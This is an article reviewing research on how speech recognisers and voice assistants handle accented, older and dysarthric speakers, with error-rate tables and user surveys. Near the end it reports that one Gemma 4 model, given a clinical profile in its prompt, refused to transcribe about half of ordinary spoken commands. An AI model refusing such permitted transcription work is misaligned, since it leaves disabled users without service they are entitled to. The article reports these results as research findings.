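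In English, the average error rate was barely above the baseline for accented speakers and below it for older speakers. The older speakers' clips were probably easier, since ageing doesn't make a voice easier to recognise and the baseline speakers read different sentences. In Chinese, both groups had error rates about five times the baseline.

The Chinese results mostly reflect the recognisers' training data. Qwen2-Audio, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 7.5% of characters wrong on the regional accents, while the other six recognisers got 38% to 63% wrong. Tay and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2-Audio's broader Chinese training data. The speech was clear enough for people, who transcribed samples from WildASR with a 4.7% error rate.

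The table suggests that current recognisers have little trouble with moderately aged voices speaking English in good recordings. It can't show that age is harder to handle in Chinese than in English, because a 55-year-old in a clean recording and a 90-year-old chatting with a friend differ in much more than language.

General-purpose models such as Gemini need a written instruction to transcribe speech, and Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same instruction in ten wordings. The error rate barely changed in English, but its standard deviation across the ten wordings was 13.7 percentage points for Chinese accents and 8.3 for older Chinese speakers. A user's results could therefore depend on how a developer worded the instruction.

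### Text that nobody spoke

WildASR also measures the hallucination rate, which counts transcripts whose meaning departs from the speech, even if they read well. Tay and colleagues calculated it for utterances of under six words, sentences they had cut off partway, and sentences mixing two languages. On short English utterances, which include commands like "stop" and "next", the rate ranged from 20.5% to 38.5% depending on the recogniser. It was 6% to 12% on cut-off English sentences and 15% to 38% on cut-off Chinese ones.

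Some of the invented passages are long. One recogniser received "so Putin took the" and completed the sentence by adding that he could handle "whatever we threw at him". Another transcribed "who identified" as "I don't know if I can". In one case the speaker said "Yeah" and the transcript read "I'm sorry, but I cannot listen to audio files".

Tay and colleagues didn't calculate hallucination rates for the accent and age sets, so WildASR can't show whether recognisers invent more text for older or accented speakers. Invented text is linked to older age indirectly, through the pauses that get some older speakers cut off.

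Pauses cause recognition errors even when the recording continues. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of speech. The average word error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6% for English conversation, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% for clean read English. For Japanese and Korean conversation, the character error rate reached about 140%, which is possible only if the recognisers added a lot of text.

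Carrick, Dethlefs and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Controlled Smart Speaker for Accurate, Real-Time Health and Care Record Management*, encountered the same problem while building a speaker for British care workers. They found two causes. The first was faint background noise during silences, which Whisper turned into phrases such as "Thank you". When a team member read a 332-word script with a three-second pause after each sentence, the WER was 185.5%. The second was recordings that ended mid-sentence. The recording of "Hopefully, sentences won't be missed out" stopped after the first "s", and Whisper wrote "Hopefully, something will work out".

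To handle silence, they compared each clip with the room's background noise, measured when the device starts, and discarded clips that weren't at least 50 times as powerful. With this check and a second one that tracks which audio has already been transcribed, the WER for the script with pauses fell to 6.0%. They chose the threshold of 50 by trying the device in quiet and noisy rooms. The threshold could also cause the device to discard a faint, breathy voice. Only one person took part in the live test.

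### Few errors on clean non-native English

WildASR's low error rates for accented English agree with those in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025), which tested five recognisers on 24 people whose first language was Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish or Vietnamese. Each person read 100 sentences in a laboratory, and four native speakers of American English read the same sentences for comparison.

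McGuire scored the transcripts by match error rate (MER), which differs from WER in one respect. Where S, D and I are the substituted, deleted and inserted words and H is the number of words the recogniser got right,

MER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

The match error rate (MER) can't exceed 100% because it counts inserted words in both the numerator and the denominator. If a user says "stop" and the transcript is "stop the music now", the word error rate (WER) is 300% but the MER is 75%. The two measures are the same when the recogniser inserts no words.

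The lowest error rates on the read sentences were 0.054 for Whisper and 0.056 for AssemblyAI's Universal-2, or about one wrong word in 18. McGuire considers this close to the accuracy of human transcribers. The highest error rate among the five systems was 0.086.

The gap between native and non-native speakers is still large in relative terms. Whisper's error rate was 0.007 for the Americans, 0.021 for Hindi speakers and 0.124 for Vietnamese speakers. At the Vietnamese rate, most six-word commands would contain an error if the errors were spread out, while an American would get through more than 20 such commands before the first error. Each group had only four people, so one hard-to-understand speaker could account for much of a group's error rate.

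### Where the large gaps come from

Other researchers have reported far higher error rates for accented English, sometimes with the same recogniser. McGuire mentions a 2024 test by Graham and Roll in which Whisper large-v3 had an MER of 0.157, three times his figure. They probably compared the transcripts with the paragraph speakers were asked to read, so any reading mistakes counted as recognition errors.

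Distance from the microphone affects recognition more than most accents do. When Tay and colleagues processed clean read English to sound as if the speaker were 4 to 16 metres away, the average WER rose from 4.1% to 15.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER rose only from 3.6% to 6.5%, while Nova 2's rose from 6.0% to 71.0%. When a voice assistant misunderstands someone with a mild accent from across a living room, the cause may be the distance rather than the accent.

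Spontaneous speech is also harder to recognise than read speech. In WildASR, the average WER for ordinary English conversation was 19.9%, nearly five times the rate for read speech. McGuire had 22 of his speakers tell a story about two people who mix up their suitcases. The best recogniser, from the company Rev, scored 0.063 with a setting that kept every "um" and "uh", and 0.103 without it, because the reference transcript included those sounds. A voice assistant doesn't need them, so some of the errors in tests of spontaneous speech are harmless.

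McGuire kept only sentences made up of the 2,800 or so most common English words, which also helped his speakers. That was sensible for a study about language learners, but it removed names and rare words, so the results can't predict how a recogniser would handle a request to call Nguyen or a question about amlodipine.

Speech recognisers also make errors on native accents. Carrick and colleagues measured a WER of 16.8% for a medium-sized version of Whisper on speakers from Britain and Ireland, ranging from 13.9% for the Midlands to 21.0% for Ireland. After they fine-tuned it on about 30 hours of such speech, the average fell to 1.0%. The real gain is probably smaller, because they tested on a random 5% of the same collection, which may include voices used in training, and they don't mention removing punctuation and capitals before counting errors. In their live test, WER fell from 15.4%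 to 6.6%.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of English accents and found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. Performance on mainstream speech was dependable throughout. For minority accents, a new generation was sometimes much worse than the one before, with word error rate rising by as much as 65 percentage points. Waiting for the next version is therefore risky, because companies update assistants automatically and an update could stop a device from recognising the speech of a user with a minority accent.

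### Pronunciation and grammar in African American English

An average for a whole dialect does not show which of its features cause errors. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tried to separate the effects of pronunciation and grammar by studying one feature of each. The pronunciation feature is shortening a final pair of consonants, so that "test" becomes "tes'" and "cold" becomes "col'". The grammatical feature is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", which African American English allows only where standard English could use a contraction ("She's happy").

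In one study, five open recognisers transcribed 10,036 stretches of speech from interviews with 223 African Americans. Overall word error rates were high, from 28.5% for a very small version of Whisper to 56.4%. Some of the errors are due to the recordings, more than a third of which date from the 1960s.

Missing verbs raised the WER much more than shortened endings did. In all five recognisers, the WER was 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher where a speaker left out "is" or "are" than where the verb was present. A shortened ending made the recogniser less likely to get that word right, but it raised the WER of the whole stretch of speech by at most 3.2 points. This increase disappeared for four of the five recognisers when each stretch was counted only once. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, although the data can't rule out a moderate interaction.

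Part of the grammar effect may be harmless. If someone says "my sugar high" and the recogniser writes "my sugar is high", that counts as an error but keeps the meaning. Mojarad and Tang didn't analyse what the recognisers wrote in place of the missing verb. But they found that other words in the same stretch of speech were also less likely to be transcribed correctly, so added verbs can't explain the whole effect.

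The pronunciation effect, however, may be larger than measured. The software used to detect shortened endings agreed with one human listener 64% of the time and with another 41%, and the two listeners agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Labels this noisy tend to hide a real difference. Shortened endings are also only one of many ways the dialect sounds different. In the 2020 test of five companies' recognisers, the gap between Black and white speakers was just as large when both said identical phrases, so grammar can't explain it.

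These results cast some doubt on the advice to speak more carefully. Pronouncing the end of "test" would fix one word, but a dropped "is" affects more of the sentence. The remedy would be for developers to train recognisers on recordings that include the dialect's grammar, because the larger recognisers made fewer errors overall but lost at least as much accuracy when the verb was missing. All five recognisers in the study are less capable than those in current assistants, which have yet to be tested for this weakness.

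### Voices over 65 and over 85

WildASR's English speakers could be as young as 50. Two other tests used speakers closer in age to the people families and clinics might buy a voice assistant for.

In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues recorded ten patients aged 65 or over from a Dutch geriatric clinic talking with a chatbot about topics such as pain, mobility and mood. The patients pressed a button to speak, so they didn't need a wake word. Whisper large-v3 did best of eight recognisers, with a word error rate (WER) of 6% when the researchers ignored capitals, punctuation and filler sounds, and 12% when they counted them. For recordings of older Dutch people reading aloud, the figures were 3% and 4%.

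These are good results for conversation, but they rest on just over 11 minutes of speech from ten people. The method also favoured the winning model, because Van Dijk's team made the reference transcripts by correcting a Whisper large-v3 draft by hand, and a corrector can easily miss a plausible mistake.

The worst failures came from short replies. Two recognisers turned "goedemiddag" ("good afternoon") into phrases meaning "I am curious", "for the world" and "green the medallion". When a patient answered "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), an older version of Whisper replaced the answer with a sentence thanking the listener for watching and saying goodbye until next time. McGuire got a similar farewell from Whisper at the end of one story. Whisper was trained on audio collected from the internet, where many videos end that way.

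Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WildElder*, collected speech by older Chinese people from 619 online videos, which makes it more varied than laboratory speech. Annotators estimated each speaker's age from the video's title, what the person said about themselves, and how they looked and sounded. The best recogniser, after fine-tuning on part of the collection, had these error rates on the rest:

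| Age | Clips tested | CER |
|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | 1,477 | 12.9% |
| 75–80 | 383 | 16.2% |
| 80–85 | 380 | 12.8% |
| 85–90 | 130 | 20.1% |
| 90–95 | 30 | 24.4% |

Errors show no clear trend between ages 70 and 85, then rise sharply after 85. A late rise is plausible because the voice keeps weakening with age, but the two oldest groups are small. The oldest has only 254 characters of speech, which may come from a handful of people.

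The two studies had different results for fine-tuning. It improved every recogniser that Wang's team tried, cutting Whisper medium's character error rate from 23.4% to 16.1%. In the Dutch test, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on older Dutch speakers had a word error rate of 14%, more than double that of the ordinary large-v3. This is probably because Wang's team trained and tested on the same kind of video, whereas the Dutch recogniser was trained on a different collection of recordings from the one used to test it. Fine-tuning on older speech in general may therefore do little for an older person in a particular clinic.

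Among younger adults, age seems to matter little. In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) tested two recognisers that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. On a set of voice commands, the differences between age groups were small, and speakers aged 42 to 54 had slightly lower error rates than those aged 17 to 28. The researchers warn that how a dataset was assembled may affect error rates more than the speakers' traits do.

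### When a group average misleads

Differences in accent can make a recogniser seem less accurate for older people. Suppose it gets 5% of words wrong for people with a mainstream accent and 20% for people with other accents, regardless of age. If 20% of the young people in a test and 60% of the old people have other accents, the average error rates are 8% for the young and 14% for the old. A company that responded by collecting more recordings of old people with mainstream accents would not fix the problem, because the gap comes from accent.

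Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) show this happening with real data in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They used Fair-speech, a collection of smart-speaker commands from 593 people who stated their age, sex, ethnicity, first language and social background. A simple comparison of averages gave odd results. Men had about twice the error rate of women. People aged 31 to 45 did worse than every other age group, although voices change little in middle age. Several groups of non-native speakers did better than average.

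Herron and colleagues then compared only people who matched on every other recorded trait, for example men and women of the same age, ethnicity, first language and background. The differences by sex and age disappeared, but every recogniser still did worse on Black speakers. The men in Fair-speech were far more likely than the women to be African American, which probably explains much of the original gap between the sexes. The comparison also explained the puzzling result for non-native speakers, because Black native speakers were the only group the recognisers handled worse than others.

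The same doubt applies to the Chinese figures for people over 85. In that collection, men had a CER of 16.9% and women 10.4%, a gap nearly as large as the one between people in their early seventies and their late eighties. Wang's team reported errors by sex and by age but not by both at once. If men are more common among the oldest speakers in the test, some of the rise after 85 is due to sex. The team also labelled each clip by strength of accent but didn't break the errors down by it.

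Matching has a price, because each added trait leaves fewer people in each group. Herron and colleagues give a formula for how many speakers a fair comparison needs. To detect a gap of 10 percentage points when individual speakers typically vary by 15, with the usual 95% confidence and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the number in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10² ≈ 35

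Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 140 people per group. McGuire tested four people per first language, and the Dutch test had ten people altogether. Recording the same people for longer helps only a little, because the samples lack variety among speakers.

Herron and colleagues also recommend averaging each person's errors first, so that talkative people don't dominate the result, as they did in the Baltimore counts of Alexa's mistakes. Their advice to consider leaving out speakers with extreme error rates is harder to accept for older users, because it may exclude someone with slurred speech after a stroke, even though it gives a steadier estimate for the group. Fair-speech has no old adults, so the finding that age made no difference is not evidence about people of 80.

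### What live voice systems pick up from a voice

Speech-to-speech models, which process audio without first transcribing it, could in principle detect that a speaker is old or has an accent and adjust to it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested whether four of these models detect age and accent. Two came from Alibaba (the Plus and Flash versions of Qwen3.5 Omni), one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) and one from OpenAI (GPT Realtime 2).

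In one accent test, five synthetic voices (Indian, Australian, Nigerian, French and Mandarin) read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, and each system was asked to name the accent. Most answers named the accent of the country the passage was about. GPT Realtime 2 called an Australian voice Italian after a passage about Italy, and cited pronunciation features that weren't in the recording. It named the right accent in at most one of 15 attempts per voice. Qwen Plus did much better, naming the right accent in 13 of 15 attempts for the Indian voice and 10 each for the Australian and French voices, but it never identified the Mandarin accent.

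In the age test, four older-sounding voices read lines written for a small child. GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 attempts, typically about five. Gemini Live gave an adult age in 19 of 40 attempts, the best result of the four systems. Five human listeners put the older voices at between 40 and 85, and they identified accents correctly in 19 of 25 judgments.

Bartelds and colleagues deliberately made the words conflict with the voice, which seldom happens so starkly in life. They also used synthetic voices. Tay and colleagues found that Whisper made errors in 3.7% of words from synthetic children's voices but 21.7% from real ones, so synthetic speech can lack much of what makes a real voice distinctive. Bartelds and colleagues did not measure how well the systems recognised the words. Their result mainly gives less reason to expect that a live voice system will work out, without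 being told, that it is talking to an 85-year-old and should wait longer. If the system estimates age from wording, it might even mistake a person with dementia who uses short, simple sentences for a child.

The systems also failed to act on some things they could detect. In one scenario, each played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four treated the call as routine and ended it in all five attempts, although three reliably recognised the distress when asked about it directly. Older people who have fallen may also say they are fine. Bartelds and colleagues tried adding instructions to pay attention to the caller's voice and, in a stronger version, not to act on the words alone. The systems mentioned the distress more often, but in 40 attempts only one of them kept the caller on the line.

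## Slurred speech in off-the-shelf systems

The tests of accent and age mostly use speakers a stranger can understand. Dysarthric speech is harder to recognize because slurring removes some of the sounds that distinguish words. Alsayegh and Masood measured how well eight commercial systems recognize it off the shelf, meaning without any adaptation to the speaker.

### Eight speakers, three levels of severity

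The recordings come from TORGO, a public collection of speech from eight people with dysarthria in North America, five with cerebral palsy and three with ALS. TORGO's creators rate the dysarthria as mild in two speakers, moderate in two and severe in four. Alsayegh and Masood kept 732 recordings of at least three words each, all from a head-worn microphone, which picks up a weak voice much better than a smart speaker across the room. On 17 and 18 September 2025 they ran the recordings through four conventional recognisers and four multimodal models, which are LLMs that accept sound as well as text.

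The table gives each system's WER. The last column combines the three groups, weighted by their number of recordings.

| System | Type | Mild | Moderate | Severe | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | Recogniser | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% | 26.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Recogniser | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% | 27.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | Recogniser | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% | 33.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | Recogniser | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% | 33.8% |
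| GPT-4o | Multimodal | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Multimodal | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multimodal | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Multimodal | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% | 39.6% |

Most systems recognised mildly slurred speech about as well as unimpaired speech. With severely slurred speech, every system got more than half the words wrong. At that rate, "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light" would have about three errors in six words. The two most accurate systems for severe speech were conventional recognisers, although a model with a broad knowledge of language might be expected to do better by filling in what slurring removes.

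Whisper's overall error rate of 27% matches none of the eight speakers' individual rates, which were 1.6%, 1.6%, 13.5%, 22.8%, 41.0%, 49.0%, 53.8% and 69.9%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of speakers. If half the recordings came from mild speakers, 40% from moderate and 10% from severe, Whisper's average would be 13%, but it would fail the severe speakers just as often. Ballati and colleagues (2018), as described by Masina and colleagues, played TORGO sentences to Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa and found an accuracy of 50% to 60%. The assistants probably worked most of the time for some speakers and almost never for others, though a buyer might have read the result as "works about half the time".

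Even one person's results vary widely from sentence to sentence. Across all eight systems, 10% of the severe speakers' recordings were transcribed perfectly and 28% had a WER of 100%. In the moderate group, 43% were perfect and only 5% had a WER of 100%. Alsayegh and Masood recommend that assistants for people with moderate dysarthria confirm a request before acting on it, which makes sense because so many requests are recognised correctly the first time. People with severe dysarthria would often have to reject the assistant's guess, and the assistant would then have to recognise the word "no". For this group, Alsayegh and Masood recommend combining voice with other kinds of input.

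Alsayegh and Masood excluded one-word and two-word recordings, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the systems recognise "no" or "stop", the word older adults in Baltimore needed to silence a reminder. The error rate for short commands could be higher than for sentences, because they give a recogniser little context, or lower, because an assistant that expects only a few possible answers can choose among those.

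The sentences may have been easier to recognise than everyday requests. Several of those that Alsayegh and Masood print, such as "Usually minus several buttons", come from a passage about a grandfather that speech therapists have used for decades and that many websites reproduce. The recognisers' training data may well have included it. Even so, the severe group's results are poor. No one in TORGO has Parkinson's disease or has had a stroke, the two conditions that cause much of the dysarthria in later life.

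### What the wrong transcripts looked like

Transcripts with many wrong words had nearly always lost much of their meaning too. Of 1,857 transcripts with a word error rate (WER) of at least 50%, only 23 kept most of the meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

OpenAI's multimodal models tended to produce too little text, though the result could still be fluent. GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost". It also produced text in the wrong language for 38 of the 284 severe recordings, and GPT-4o Mini did so for 54. One English phrase became something that looks like Welsh. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to produce too much text, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,000 words for an eight-word sentence. Alsayegh and Masood capped the WER of each recording at 100% so that such cases wouldn't dominate the averages. The cap is sensible,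 but it means the averages don't show how extreme the worst output was.

The systems were also slow for conversation, where people usually reply within about half a second. Alsayegh and Masood estimate that GPT-4o Mini typically took 1.6 seconds to produce a transcript and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13. AssemblyAI, the most accurate system for severe speech, took about seven seconds, so someone who needed three attempts would wait about 20 seconds. Services built for live conversation should be faster.

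### Older and newer figures

Older figures show the same steep decline. Mills, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*, reviewed five studies of voice assistants and speech difficulties. One tested Google's cloud recogniser on people with ALS and healthy speakers. The software recognised 82% of words from people whose speech was normally intelligible, 77% at mild impairment, 49% at moderate, 24% at severe and 3.9% at profound.

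Going by its WER on TORGO, Whisper got roughly 98% of words right for mild speakers, 82% for moderate and 47% for severe. Recognisers have clearly improved, but the two sets of figures don't show by how much for impaired speech in particular. The ALS test grouped people by intelligibility, while TORGO uses its own severity labels, which don't come from a standard clinical assessment. The older recogniser also missed 18% of words from people with normal speech, so some of the improvement is unrelated to dysarthria. TORGO has no profound group, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 3.9%.

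Newer systems are not clearly more accurate. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel et al., 2026) compared 25 systems on 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, a large American collection of impaired speech. Qwen3-ASR had the lowest WER, at 13.4%. Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, had 14.4%, and Cohere Transcribe, released in March 2026, had 14.5%. These averages are about half of Whisper's on TORGO, mainly because the speakers differ. Two thirds of the recordings come from people with Parkinson's disease, and only 21 come from people with severe impairment.

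### Telling the model about the speaker

A listener who knows that a friend drops the ends of words can allow for it. Clinics often have this kind of information about a patient's speech on file, and multimodal models accept written instructions along with audio, so in principle a note about the speaker could replace months of collecting recordings.

Alsayegh and Masood tested whether telling a model that speech is dysarthric improves its transcripts. Their longest instruction described the speech as dysarthric and possibly slurred, slow or imprecise, and asked for a word-for-word transcript in English. Their shortest asked only for an English transcript. On severely dysarthric speech, GPT-4o's word error rate fell from 60.1% to 52.9% with the long instruction and to 54.5% with the short one. GPT-4o Mini's fell from 66.0% to about 55% with either. Mentioning the dysarthria therefore added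 little. Most of the gain seems to have come from specifying English, since the number of transcripts in other languages dropped from 38 and 54 for the two models to 11 at most.

The Gemini models rarely changed language even without instructions, and the instructions didn't consistently help them. The long instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER on moderate speech from 22.5% to 27.1%. The instructions improved GPT-4o, but only to the level of Whisper, which had none.

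Moure and colleagues gave ten audio-language models, which take in both sound and text, the same recordings with and without clinical information in the prompt. The simplest clinical prompt named the diagnosis. The most detailed included a clinician's ratings of the recording for features including imprecise consonants, slow speech, nasal tone, breathiness, tremor and flat pitch.

None of the ten models made real use of it. Four hardly changed, and five got worse. WER rose most, by 20 percentage points, for a version of Google's Gemma 4 that writes out its reasoning before it answers, largely because it left out much of the transcript. The tenth model, Audio Flamingo 3, appeared to improve from a WER of 49.5% to about 16%. But with no instruction it had been describing the recordings instead of transcribing them, and any prompt that set out the task corrected this.

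To find out why the other models got worse, Moure and colleagues replaced the clinical details in the prompt on two of the models. They used another speaker's diagnosis and ratings, or unrelated text or general transcription advice of the same length. Accuracy fell whether the clinical details belonged to the speaker or to someone else, and it fell almost as much with unrelated text. General advice lowered it the least. So the drop came from adding text that wasn't an instruction, rather than from wrong inferences about the diagnosis, probably because the models' training had rarely included such text.

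Some of the resulting errors would be serious in a voice assistant. Mistral's Voxtral-Small went from 2.6% to 8.3% of transcripts with a WER above 100%. Some models wrote the repetitions and hesitations described in the clinical profile, whether or not they were in the recording. Another Gemma 4 model treated short recordings as requests and declined them. With the clinical profile in the prompt, it refused to transcribe 52% of the digital assistant commands that speakers had read out, with answers such as "I cannot fulfill this request".

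### What fine-tuning repaired

Moure and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on the same collection, always testing on people whose voices were not in the training data. They trained one version of each model on audio alone and the other on audio with various kinds of clinical prompt.

| | Voxtral-Small | Gemma-4-E2B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, audio only | 13.9% | 30.2% |
| Fine-tuned on audio only | 6.7% | 20.4% |
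| Fine-tuned with clinical profiles, tested with them | 6.6% | 20.4% |
| Profile used only for the hardest recordings | 6.0% | 18.3% |

Fine-tuning halved Voxtral-Small's errors and cut Gemma's by a third. It also stopped clinical prompts from making recognition worse. But the profiles in the prompts added almost nothing overall. For Voxtral-Small, another speaker's profile worked as well as the correct one, and Gemma did better with the correct profile by less than half a percentage point. The models had learned to handle clinical text in the prompt, but there was little sign that they had learned to interpret it.

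The last row suggests that further gains may be possible. Adding the profile lowered Voxtral-Small's WER by about 12 points on recordings that the audio-only version got more than 40% wrong, but it raised errors slightly on easy recordings, and the two effects cancelled out. Speakers with Down syndrome gained the most from the version trained with profiles, while those with cerebral palsy did marginally worse, possibly by chance.

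Part of the gain on hard recordings may come from how those recordings were selected. A second system of equal quality will usually do better on the recordings where the first did worst, because some of the first system's failures were due to chance. Using the profile selectively also requires knowing in advance which recordings are hard. Moure and colleagues identified them from the correct transcripts, which a voice assistant doesn't have. They tried several substitutes, including clinicians' severity ratings, and none worked.

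Telling today's assistant that the speaker has Parkinson's disease is therefore of little help. Training on impaired speech made far more difference than describing the impairment to the system. However, the test included only 21 recordings of severely impaired speech, so the figures in the table provide almost no information about the people with the greatest difficulty.

### How people with Parkinson's disease get on

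Tests on recordings leave out the timing of a live exchange. When Masina and colleagues had disabled adults in Italy operate a Google Home, 58.5% of attempts succeeded. Of the 182 errors, 41% came from wrong phrasing and another 41% from wrong timing, because people began before the device was ready or waited too long after it replied. Only 8% came from pronunciation, mostly of English names such as Netflix. These participants had only mild trouble forming words on average, and the device handled strong regional accents, so pronunciation would surely cause a larger share of errors among people with severely impaired speech, like some of the speakers in TORGO.

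*Attitudes Toward the Use of Voice-Assisted Technologies Among People With Parkinson Disease* (Duffy, Synnott and colleagues, 2021) is the largest account of everyday use. In March and April 2019, the charity Parkinson's UK emailed the survey to its research network, and 290 people completed it. Most were over 55, and 79% said that they or others had noticed changes in their speech or voice. Of the 166 who used a voice assistant, 55% said it worked always or most of the time, 31% said some of the time, and 3% said never.

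Respondents also answered a separate question about how well the assistant understood their voice. Eighteen per cent never or rarely had to repeat themselves, 37% sometimes did, and 45% often, usually or always did. People who have to repeat themselves may still consider the assistant to be working if it understands them on the second attempt.

In their comments, 52 people said that the device misinterpreted them, and 19 linked the problem to Parkinson's disease or to their speech. "Sometimes my voice is too quiet for Apple Siri," one wrote. Nine mentioned accent or intonation, including one person with a Scottish accent. Someone with both a Scottish accent and Parkinson's disease cannot tell which one caused the error.

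People kept using assistants partly because the alternatives were also difficult. Fifty-two of the 166 respondents used one specifically to help with Parkinson's disease, and most of these dictated text, often because a tremor made typing hard. They need accurate transcripts more than people who only ask for music, because a message can contain any word. One respondent complained of spending a lot of time on corrections.

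Users mainly responded to failures by repeating the request more loudly, slowly and clearly. In one of the studies that Mills and colleagues reviewed, people who stammer also moved closer to the speaker, planned their words and changed how they breathed. For *Exploring the Perceptions of Voice-Assisted Technology as a Tool*, Mills, Duffy and colleagues (2025) held focus groups in Belfast with eight people who had Parkinson's disease and seven carers. Their frustrations were much the same as in the survey five years earlier. The devices didn't understand them, stopped listening too soon and couldn't hold a conversation.

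### Assistants as speech practice

Parkinson's disease often distorts people's sense of how loudly they are speaking. They may feel they are shouting when their voice is at an ordinary volume, so a relative's request to speak up can seem unreasonable. A standard treatment, LSVT LOUD, retrains this judgement in four sessions a week for four weeks, followed by practice at home. Only about half of people with Parkinson's in Britain see a speech therapist, and many find the exercises tiring and repetitive.

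A smart speaker might supply some of the practice in speaking loudly enough. Many homes already have one, people can repeat themselves without trying a listener's patience, and they have their own reasons to want their requests to work. When a request fails, the person knows something was wrong with the attempt and can try again more loudly. On some devices, a very quiet request can trigger a whisper mode, and the whispered reply is a fairly clear sign that the person spoke too softly. One survey respondent said, "I have to concentrate to say 'Alexa' loud enough."

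Duffy and colleagues asked users whether their speech had changed since they started using an assistant. These are the answers of the 108 users with speech symptoms. People could agree with more than one statement.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I have not noticed any change | 43% |
| The assistant asks me to repeat myself less | 25% |
| My voice is clearer | 15% |
| I am more confident in my speech | 14% |
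| My voice is louder | 13% |
| Other people ask me to repeat myself less | 10% |
| I am less confident in my speech | 9% |

The second row is weak evidence that anyone's speech improved. As Duffy and colleagues point out, users may have learned which commands work, or the recogniser may have improved. People may also have stopped making requests that kept failing, as older Alexa users elsewhere have done. The answers about other people are more interesting, because familiarity with Alexa can't explain why a neighbour understands someone better. But only 11 people agreed with that statement, and therapy or new medication might explain some of their answers. The survey had no comparison group and no voice recordings.

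The best evidence for a real effect comes from adults with mild to moderate intellectual disability. In a partly randomised trial described in Mills and colleagues' review, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave some of them smart speakers, which they used for about 12 weeks. Listeners who didn't know who had received a device then rated recordings of the participants' speech. Intelligibility improved more in the group with smart speakers, both for words they would use with the device and, slightly less, for unrelated words, which suggests that the practice carried over to ordinary speech. The trial had 48 participants and didn't compare the devices with therapy. Parkinson's disease makes speech worse over time and distorts people's sense of their own loudness, so the same practice might help people with Parkinson's either more or less than it helped these participants.

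Smart speakers also give poor feedback on speech. A user who hears "Sorry, I didn't understand that" doesn't learn whether they were too quiet, too fast or slurring, whereas a therapist would explain and demonstrate. The user might even adopt a strained or unnatural way of speaking because it happened to work once.

TORGO's results also suggest that the feedback helps only some people. For the mild speakers, 87% of transcripts were perfect, so an assistant would seldom prompt them to speak more clearly, even if a stranger in a noisy shop would. For the severe speakers, recognition failed so often that a clearer attempt might still fail. People with moderate impairment had mixed enough results for extra effort to make a visible difference. As recognisers improve, they will transcribe the milder speakers in this group too reliably for the feedback to help them.

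In *Voice-Assisted Technology for People With Parkinson's Disease Experiencing Speech and Voice Difficulties*, Mills, Kernohan and colleagues (2026) brought 20 people together to design improvements. The participants included people with Parkinson's disease, carers, speech therapists, charity staff and technology specialists. They accepted that better recognition could make smart speakers less useful for speech practice, but they still wanted devices that learned a person's speech over time and handled regional accents. That seems the right priority, because a person who wants the light off at night shouldn't have to do a speech exercise first.

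Practice could instead be a separate activity that people choose. The participants asked for spoken encouragement to talk louder, a display of their volume, and a transcript of what the device had recognised. The transcript would be the most informative, because it would show which word went wrong. Mills and colleagues suggest an adjustable strictness setting for the recogniser, so that one device could accept less clear speech in daily use and require clearer speech during exercises.

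The researchers turned participants' ideas into two plans, one for guides to using smart speakers in therapy and one for new features. Nobody has yet tested either with patients. A guide would have some value immediately, since several of the features participants wanted already exist as settings. For instance, participants asked for more time to finish a sentence, but only a few knew that Alexa's adaptive listening option provides it.

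### Taking the blame for the device

Practicing speech with a voice assistant depends on people treating a failed request as information about their voice, but the failure often reflects the device. On the same TORGO recordings of speakers with severe dysarthria, AssemblyAI had a word error rate of 100% for about 15% of them and GPT-4o Mini for about 38%. A person using GPT-4o Mini would therefore have had more than twice as many complete failures without speaking any worse.

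Users can't see this comparison, and some conclude that they are at fault. The 2025 review by Mills and colleagues mentions a woman with ALS who blamed herself whenever captioning software got her words wrong. In the survey, ten of the 108 users with speech symptoms said their confidence in their speech had decreased since they started using an assistant, while 15 said it had increased. The decrease might reflect the disease getting worse, or it might come from users hearing several times a day that the assistant has not understood them.

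Self-blame does the most harm when extra effort can't help. Someone who speaks quietly can often be understood by speaking up, and may feel encouraged, but someone with advanced ALS can't make their speech clearer by trying harder. An automatic update can also change how well the assistant recognizes a person, so their speech seems to have improved or worsened when it hasn't changed.

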